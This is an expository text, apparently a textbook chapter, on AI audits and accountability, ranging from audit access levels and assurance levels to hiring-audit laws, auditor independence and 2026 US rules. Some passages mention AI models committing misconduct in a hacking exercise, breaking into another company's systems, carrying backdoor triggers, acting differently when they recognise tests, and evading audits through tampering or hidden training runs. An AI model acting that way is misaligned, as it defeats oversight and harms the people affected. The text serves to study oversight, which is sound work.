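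Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and found no single root cause. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the exercises were not directly rewarding it. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced the bias on a separate test.

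That last result is useful, but a remedy that works does not necessarily reveal the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic's finding that the bias did not increase during reinforcement learning counts somewhat against this, although the model could have acquired the bias earlier in training. The Institute's researchers acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and that they lacked the information about training they needed to explain the bias confidently.

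### How much explanation accountability requires

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns the conduct of people and organisations, much of which is clear even when the model's behaviour is hard to explain. The Institute chose to connect a hacking exercise to the internet. Bot Mutiny quotes its acceptance that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". Anthropic has acknowledged that its tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. A forum does not need to know which training choice shaped the model to judge whether either organisation took enough care.

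The records needed for such a judgement are often ordinary documents. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping an organisation's records of approvals, changes to safeguards and the risks it assumed, alongside the technical logs. In the passport case, a regulator would learn more about responsibility from a note showing that a manager had approved unrestricted messaging than from a list of influential training examples.

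A partial explanation is less satisfactory when several companies contributed to the training. If the flaw came from a contractor's feedback, the developer may have to answer for it alone because nobody can trace the flaw beyond the developer. This is not unjust under Kiener's view of answerability, but the contractor can still sell the same feedback to someone else.

Developers also find it hard to confirm a repair without knowing the cause. A developer can show that its retrained model passes the tests the old version failed, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. A regulator could reasonably insist on precautions that work whether or not the cause is known. For example, the travel company's agent sent no passport numbers once it lost the ability to send messages, whichever version of the model it was running.

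## What an AI audit is and how one is carried out

The argument's fourth premise is that someone competent and independent can check the claims used to justify putting a system into use, usually through an audit. Accident investigators begin with a harm and work back to its causes, and by then it is too late to check those claims.

### Criteria, evidence, a finding and a reader

Auditors compare an AI system, or the organisation behind it, with criteria stated in advance. They collect evidence, reach a finding on each criterion, and report to someone who will use the findings, such as a regulator deciding whether to grant a permit.

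The choice of criterion can matter more than the quality of the evidence. Suppose a city licenses driverless taxis only if their camera software misses children no more than twice as often as adults in the same light. An auditor repeats the test of the invented pedestrian detector described earlier. The detector fails in daylight, where it misses 4% of children and 1% of adults, but passes in low light, where it misses 30% of children and 15% of adults. The auditor tested it correctly, but because the city chose a poor criterion, the detector passed in the conditions where it misses the most children.

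The IEEE, an engineering society, defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software and the processes behind it conform to regulations, standards, plans and similar requirements. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) adopt this definition in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) add in *AI auditing* that an audit must have a specific target and aim at accountability. By their definition, researchers who train a model as a demonstration and measure its fairness have not carried out an audit.

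A test produces a measurement, such as a 30% miss rate. That measurement becomes evidence in an audit once somebody compares it with a criterion. Red-teamers attack a system to find out how it can fail. They may get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, but that does not show how often other users would get the same answer. The chatbot may still be unsafe even if all their attacks fail.

A certificate is a statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. Certifiers often rely on an audit, but American carmakers certify their own cars without one. Accident investigators ask why a particular event happened, and may blame conditions that no rule prohibited. An auditor who checked Uber's test programme against Arizona's rules in early 2018 would have found little to fault, because Arizona required so little.

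### Employees, contractors and uninvited outsiders

An internal auditor works for the company but not on the team that built the system. A contracted third-party auditor works for a separate organisation that has an agreement with the company, as TÜV SÜD did with Waymo. Academics, journalists and campaign groups often audit a company's products uninvited.

Birhane and colleagues use "internal" differently, applying it to any auditor under contract to the company. They observe that such auditors typically try to limit the company's legal liability. Because definitions vary, comparing studies of "external" audits requires checking whether each study includes hired firms.

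Auditors working under contract usually get better access, but trust in their findings also depends on who selects and pays them. Uninvited auditors can choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the company. Some test a substitute instead. For example, researchers auditing Proctorio, which sells software for supervising online exams, tested OpenCV, the open-source software that Proctorio's product builds on. The company can easily reply that its product may behave differently from the substitute.

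### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote an audit procedure for employees to follow before a product launch. They argued that outside audits tend to come after a system has hurt people, and that outsiders usually see only the system's outputs. They described auditing as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and considered this a virtue in an industry that releases products quickly.

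They illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants software that screens for child abuse.

The audit starts with scoping, when the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. The product team supplies its project proposal and a statement of the ethical principles it has promised to follow, and the auditors use those principles as criteria. They write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment that considers how severe the harms could be. For the photo booth, they expect nothing worse than annoyed or excluded customers, but an error by the screening software could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

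During mapping, the auditors find out who built each part and how it might fail. They produce a list of the people involved, a map of the system's development and a report on their interviews with engineers. The list helps with the problem of many hands because it records who contributed what before anyone has a reason to hide their part.

The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they ask how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. A fault tree instead starts with a failure and traces it back to possible causes. For the screening software, the failure modes and effects analysis shows that false alarms would overwhelm staff and could separate families, while missed cases would leave children in danger. The photo booth would fail people who express happiness differently, including some autistic people, and people from cultures with other customs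 about smiling.

The auditors next collect the documents that the engineers should already have written, including model cards and datasheets, and record them on a checklist. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the team to write it. The datasheet for the photo booth's training images shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors have a reason to test the booth on older customers.

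In the testing stage, auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they predicted. They show the smile detector images designed to confuse it. They run the screening software on a varied set of profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They record the results in a chart that ranks each risk by likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan of repairs. For the photo booth, the company might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. It might delay or cancel the screening software. The auditors put all the documents in a design history file, a type of record borrowed from makers of medical devices, and write a summary report.

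After harm occurs, that file could show an investigator which dangers the company foresaw and what it decided to do about them. But the procedure does not specify how good a result must be. For example, Raji and colleagues leave it to future standards to determine how close a system's performance must be for different groups. Since the criteria are the company's own principles, a company that has promised little can pass easily.

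Raji and colleagues regard internal audits as only one part of a wider set of checks, and acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. Both clients in their examples are fictional, so the examples show how the stages fit together but not whether a real company would give up a valuable contract on its auditors' advice.

### How much an auditor must see

An outside auditor has to ask for information that an employee can often look up. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them retrain the model and inspect its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Grey-box access includes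 only some of this. "Outside-the-box" access, or documentary access, covers code, training data, design records and the developer's own test results.

The hypothetical developer's model card claimed in March that its detector missed fewer than 5% of children in low light, although a test in February had found that it missed 30%. With black-box access, an auditor could run the detector on pictures of children at dusk and discover that the claim was false. With white-box access, the auditor could also use gradients to see which details in a picture make the detector label a pedestrian as a shadow. But the auditor would need the company's documents to show that the developer had the true figure before it published the false one.

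Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is a poor way to find rare failures, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose someone has trained a chatbot to misbehave whenever it reads a secret sequence of five words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ such sequences. At a million tests a second, an auditor would need about three million years to try them all. White-box methods can use gradients to guide the search, though they do not guarantee success.

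A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a chatbot refused a dangerous request because of its training or because a separate filter blocked it. If the model depends on the filter, anyone who steals the weights can run it without that protection. An auditor who is allowed to retrain the model can check whether training it on a few harmful examples brings back abilities the developer tried to remove.

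In another of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. Black-box tests can show only that it did not do so in the conversations the auditor tried. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they do not, the model has nothing to base such flattery on. This check will rarely settle the question, however. A capable model's activations probably do contain a trace of a user's stated politics, but that does not prove the model flatters anyone, and an auditor who finds no trace may have used too weak a method.

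*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a counterpart to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. This access lets auditors query an AI system repeatedly, gives results that reflect how the system would behave in practice, and works whatever is inside the system. It also poses less risk to the company than opening up the model would.

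The two papers are compatible, because the minimum level of access may not be enough for every audit. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor needs only a hiring tool's outputs to calculate how often it selects men and women. Outputs are much weaker evidence that a model could never help someone build a weapon, because that claim covers every possible input. For this reason, Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditors had.

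### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 call for verifiable claims, later helped propose a standard way to state how far readers can rely on an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
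|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal information and written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, safety cases, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
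| 3: high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

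An assurance level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, so they could report with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At level 1, auditors might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would rely heavily on what the company told them, and in some fields their work would not count as an audit.

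At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false picture of the rest. For example, auditors may approve a public chatbot while employees use a version with fewer restrictions, or the company may relax a filter a week after the auditors leave. An audit limited to public products would not cover a system such as the OpenAI research model that gained internet access in September 2026.

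Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best anyone had achieved by December 2025. In one of the first examples, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. They usually assessed a system once, under confidential contracts, and seldom looked at how the company made decisions.

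The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the developers of the most advanced systems. In January 2026 its contributors expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but stressed how uncertain these dates were. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they could gain business from more auditing, but they also know better than most people how much companies let auditors see.

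The labels would be useful beyond frontier AI. The scheme does not cover Waymo's taxis because they are not general-purpose systems, but a similar label would have helped readers judge how much to rely on TÜV SÜD's audit.

### Confidentiality and security

Deeper access increases the risk of a leak. A competitor could profit from a developer's training methods, and criminals could run a stolen model without its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. A developer can reasonably argue that every additional person with access makes theft easier, and that theft would also harm the public.

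Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model without taking a copy of it. Auditors can run white-box tests through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can also develop tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit those tests to be run on the real ones. Auditors who need unrestricted access can work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

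These methods need careful design because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model, although a developer can probably share a small part of the weights safely. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which developers can object to a request and someone else decides. The technology is also young. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

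Auditors who reveal secrets can face penalties under contracts and professional rules, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a fair point about trade secrets, but it does not fully answer the security objection, because auditors add to the number of people with access. Casper and colleagues also doubt that, without new laws, a developer could discipline visiting auditors as effectively as its own staff.

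It may be best to give auditors the access they need to check each particular claim. To find out whether managers followed their own release policy, for example, an auditor needs the minutes of their meetings, not the model's weights. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors may. That would at least stop a company from using secrecy to obtain a clean report.

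### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

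The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women for interview:

impact ratio for women = 40% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a reason to look more closely at possible discrimination. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 48% of women.

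Auditors should report the number of applicants along with the ratio. If the tool selected six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but with so few applicants the gap could easily arise by chance. The ratio also does not explain the gap, which might come from biased training data or a real difference in the applicants' qualifications.

Local Law 144 specifies the measurement but sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law was meant to let applicants avoid biased employers, and to push companies towards fairer tools through the prospect of publicity and lawsuits.

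To see whether employers were complying, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search employers' websites in October and November 2023. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

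The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer that has published no report may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

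Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, a suspiciously small number. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Declining may be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.67 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

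The reports also omitted about a fifth of the ratios, because the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios concerned Indigenous groups. Leaving out small groups avoids unreliable figures, but it could also hide severe discrimination against them.

The sample consisted mostly of companies that recruit Cornell University graduates, and the law was only a few months old. Compliance may have differed among other employers and may have changed since.

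In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller also criticized the city's enforcement of the law, in an audit of the responsible city department covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

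The department relied on complaints to find violations, so the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. DLA Piper also reports that the department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

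The comptroller's staff could make a stronger case than the students because they had more access. They knew which files the department had reviewed and what it had concluded. The students could see only public web pages, so when they found nothing, they could not say why.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

An uninvited audit with only black-box access can still have a large effect. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared error rates by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

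Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
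| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Comparing the first three companies with Amazon and Kairos supports the view that naming companies in public led them to fix the problem. General progress in face analysis should have helped Amazon and Kairos too, but their error rates were similar to those of the first three before the audit. Chance does not explain the difference. With 271 photographs of darker-skinned women in the set, the 95% interval for Amazon's error rate on them is about 26% to 37%.

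The follow-up audit does not prove that publicly naming companies caused their products to improve. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, whose products may have started out worse and improved just as fast. Earlier measurements of all five products would have made the comparison much stronger. The sample of five companies was also small, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name first. Because the follow-up used the same photographs, some of the improvement may apply only to similar pictures. A new set of photographs would have tested this better.

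Even so, the evidence that this audit had an effect is unusually good. The researchers used a measurable criterion, published results for named products, and later checked those products again. Few audits include a follow-up check, which needs no special access.

### How often audits have consequences

To study auditing more broadly, Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022 and reviewed the work of journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They describe recalls, redesigned products, new company policies and legal restrictions as "fairly uncommon" results of AI audits.

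The sample of 341 academic papers makes auditing look somewhat less effective than it is. Some of the papers propose methods or criticise auditing as a practice, so nobody would expect them to lead to a recall. A company may also fix a fault quietly without crediting the people who found it. But Birhane and colleagues contrast AI with older fields of auditing, where findings more reliably change what companies do.

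They treat communicating the results as a separate stage of the audit, because a finding has to reach someone who can act on it. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies before publication and then publicly named the companies. In New York, the students opened 17 to 19 web pages on average while looking for an employer's notice or audit report, and often ran out of time before finding one.

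## The independence of auditors and investigators

New York employers choose who audits their hiring software, and some have reportedly kept the results private. The argument's fourth premise therefore requires more than an honest, skilled outside auditor.

### What an auditor can depend on a company for

An auditor's independence depends at least on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the criteria, who may publish the findings, and who checks the auditor's work.

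Who chooses the auditor matters even if nobody cheats. Suppose ten firms could audit the taxi company in Molly's case, and each has a 10% chance of missing the detector's weakness in low light by honest mistake. If the city picks one firm at random, there is a 10% chance that the audit misses the fault. If the company can commission all ten and publish the report it likes best, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, provided the firms' errors are unrelated. Few companies would pay for ten audits, but a company that asks around before signing a contract can learn which firm is the most lenient.

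Payment creates a different pressure. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly if

*p* × *L* > *F*

where *p* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, *L* is what the auditor would then lose, and *F* is the business the auditor would lose by telling the truth. Suppose the taxi company pays $1 million a year and would probably renew the contract for ten years, so *F* is about $10 million. If exposure would cost the auditor $50 million but has only a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $5 million, and lying pays. Most auditors also care about doing honest work, so the formula measures temptation and doesn't predict conduct. But it shows why a ban on paying extra for a good result is not enough. In this example, the temptation comes from the hope of being hired again.

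A company can also limit what an auditor examines. The taxi company might ask only whether its staff follow the safety manual, then publish an accurate, clean report that does not cover children at dusk. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and has helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the example is realistic.

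The other protections can be useless if auditors cannot decide what to publish. If the contract forbids disclosure, an auditor who finds that the software misses 30% of children can refuse to sign a clean report but cannot warn the city.

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron failed on several of these points. Enron, an American energy company that hid debts in partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen's partners thought the total could reach $100 million a year. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its Enron work. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying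 documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, cites Andersen to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which gives auditors a strong reason to protect their reputations. *L* in the formula was enormous, but the threat did not deter Andersen. Exposure may have seemed unlikely, and the partners who served Enron benefited from its fees while the whole firm bore the risk.

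Oversight of Andersen was also weak. Large accounting firms reviewed one another, and about a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte announced that Andersen's quality controls had passed its review. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, although those companies still pay for the audit. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board chooses risky audits to inspect, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

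### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

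The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers visited a random sample of these plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

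Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness, because careless readings would fall on both sides.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Firms that audited plants in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully in the treatment group. This suggests that the old system contributed more to false reporting than the auditors' character did.

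Emissions from plants in the treatment group also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. If emissions followed a bell curve, a plant in the middle of the range would have moved to about the 42nd percentile. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties. The researchers measured emissions in a separate survey of the plants, so this result does not depend on the auditors' reports.

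When an AI company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor faces the same temptation as under the old Gujarat system. Central assignment reduces *F*, because an auditor who reports bad news loses no future business. Repeat measurements raise *p*, even if the regulator repeats only a minority of tests. If it repeats one test in five at random, an auditor who falsifies five results has a 67% chance of having at least one of them repeated, and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance.

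Repeating a test exposes a false report only if the test has a right answer. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings, but auditors who assess whether a laboratory has done enough to stop its model helping terrorists may honestly disagree, and a third opinion would not show who was wrong. Repeat checks therefore suit the parts of an AI audit that produce a number, such as the miss rate of a pedestrian detector or an impact ratio in New York, and questions of fact, such as whether a company ran a test on the date it claims.

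Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had enough firms that could measure smoke, but very few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and some of them may already work for a competitor of the company they are assigned to audit. A regulator could exclude those organisations from the draw, but might then have only one or two left.

The experiment does not show which change produced the results, because the treatment group received the changes together. A government that adopted only random assignment, or only a central fund, could not count on the same result. The plants cut emissions partly because the reports were honest and partly because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An AI company may face no such threat. The experiment lasted two years, which may also be too short for plants and auditors to find new ways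 to collude.

### American laws and proposals of 2026

American legislators wrote several sets of rules for AI auditors in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) was the first of them to require audits of the developers of the most powerful models. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set level of computing power must hire an independent auditor every year.

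California passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The second, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law.

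The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require yearly compliance audits of large developers and ongoing assessment of the very largest by federally licensed verifiers. The House sent it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord under which an outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, but there is no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

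| | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The developer | The client, from a state register | The developer; the very largest must choose a licensed verifier | The company |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The client may pay, whatever the result | The developer; funding rules for verifiers to follow | Not stated |
| Criteria | The act's list of topics and the developer's own safety framework | Standards for auditors, not for AI systems | The developer's framework; for the very largest, also whether it is adequate | Whether the company's controls work |
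| Who publishes | The developer, with redactions | No duty to publish in SB 813 | The developer, with redactions; government can see the full text | Not stated |
| Who checks the auditor | No named body | The state, which can remove it from the register | The Commerce Department, which can revoke a licence | Not stated |

All of these schemes let the company choose its auditor, and none pays the auditor from a central fund. Illinois, California and the federal bill all ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the company. Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a "financial interest" in each other. It does not define the term, so a firm that had advised the developer on its safety framework might argue that it has none. The auditor's report must at least disclose any conflicts of interest.

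AB 1405 covers personal conflicts more directly. According to the digest of the bill on CalMatters, an auditor may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The bill also protects employees of audit firms who report wrongdoing. The job rule should help, but an auditor who hopes to join the company may still be lenient during the audit and apply afterward.

An investigator can depend on a company for free services as well as money. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR investigated. It used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to an article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page. This does not mean that METR softened its findings, but an investigator who can afford an inquiry only with the subject's help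 has something to lose by offending the subject. A model might also miss the same problems as others in its family.

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has the broadest audit criteria. In Illinois, a developer's safety framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer would treat a model as dangerous, but the developer chooses those thresholds. An auditor can therefore report whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is strict enough. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also judge whether the framework and safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk. The bill defines risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This would stop a developer from passing with a weak framework, but two verifiers could easily weigh the benefits differently.

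The bill would also weaken the company's control over the findings. A verifier would have to send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer could not see a bad report first and bargain over its wording, though it could still lobby the verifier during the assessment. Officials could read the full report and review redactions that seemed too broad. In Illinois, the developer receives the report, chooses the redactions within legal limits, and has 30 days to publish the redacted version. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy.

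The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. But repeat assessments would happen only when an official ordered them, so verifiers would have less to fear if they expected such orders to be rare.

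Under another clause, victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed verifier unless they proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The argument for this clause is that no firm could insure itself against a disaster costing billions, so without protection nobody would take the work. That seems right for honest mistakes. But the clause also leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent to gross carelessness, and a government with only three licensed verifiers may hesitate to revoke a licence.

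The accord is the least detailed on independence. Desai points out that it does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. The auditors report to an independent committee of the company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord does have the advantage of bringing in auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins, and their first reports may reveal which rules are missing.

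### Self-assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets criteria in law but often lets providers check their own compliance. For most high-risk systems in the listed fields, such as recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", under which no outsider has to see the technical file before the product is sold. The provider checks its own quality management and the file against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

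Providers of biometric systems such as face recognition must use a notified body, a firm that a national authority has approved to assess products, unless the provider has fully applied official standards. AI in medical devices and other regulated products is subject to the rules for those products, which often require a notified body too. The authority supervises these firms, and they may not help design what they assess, but the provider usually chooses and pays the firm that assesses its product.

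This arrangement failed in Europe when the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland made eight inspection visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It did not examine the implants or the business records that could have shown what silicone the company bought. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to do either unless they had evidence that something was wrong. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced inspections.

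An outside assessor can be legally separate from a manufacturer and still see only what the manufacturer chooses to show. Even so, self-assessment is weaker, because nobody outside sees anything until an authority asks. The drafters of the AI Act justified self-assessment on the grounds that certifiers had little experience with AI and should have a limited role at first. Authorities can later demand the manufacturer's documentation and test the product, which may be enough if they have the staff to do it often.

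### The NTSB and its parties

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, is independent because Congress funds it, so no carmaker can threaten to take its business elsewhere. It is also separate from the Department of Transportation and NHTSA, which left it free to criticise NHTSA's voluntary guidance after Tempe. The board chooses which crashes to examine and what to ask, and it publishes the report itself. Cruise and its owner, by contrast, jointly chose and paid the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct.

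The NTSB has about 400 employees to cover aircraft, ships, trains, pipelines and roads, so it cannot employ an expert on every machine. It relies on a "party system", in which it invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved in an accident to supply technical specialists. The specialists join groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, that examine matters such as the vehicle's software or the road. They help gather and check the facts. NTSB staff then analyse the facts without the parties, though the parties may submit their own proposed findings. The board members vote on the probable cause.

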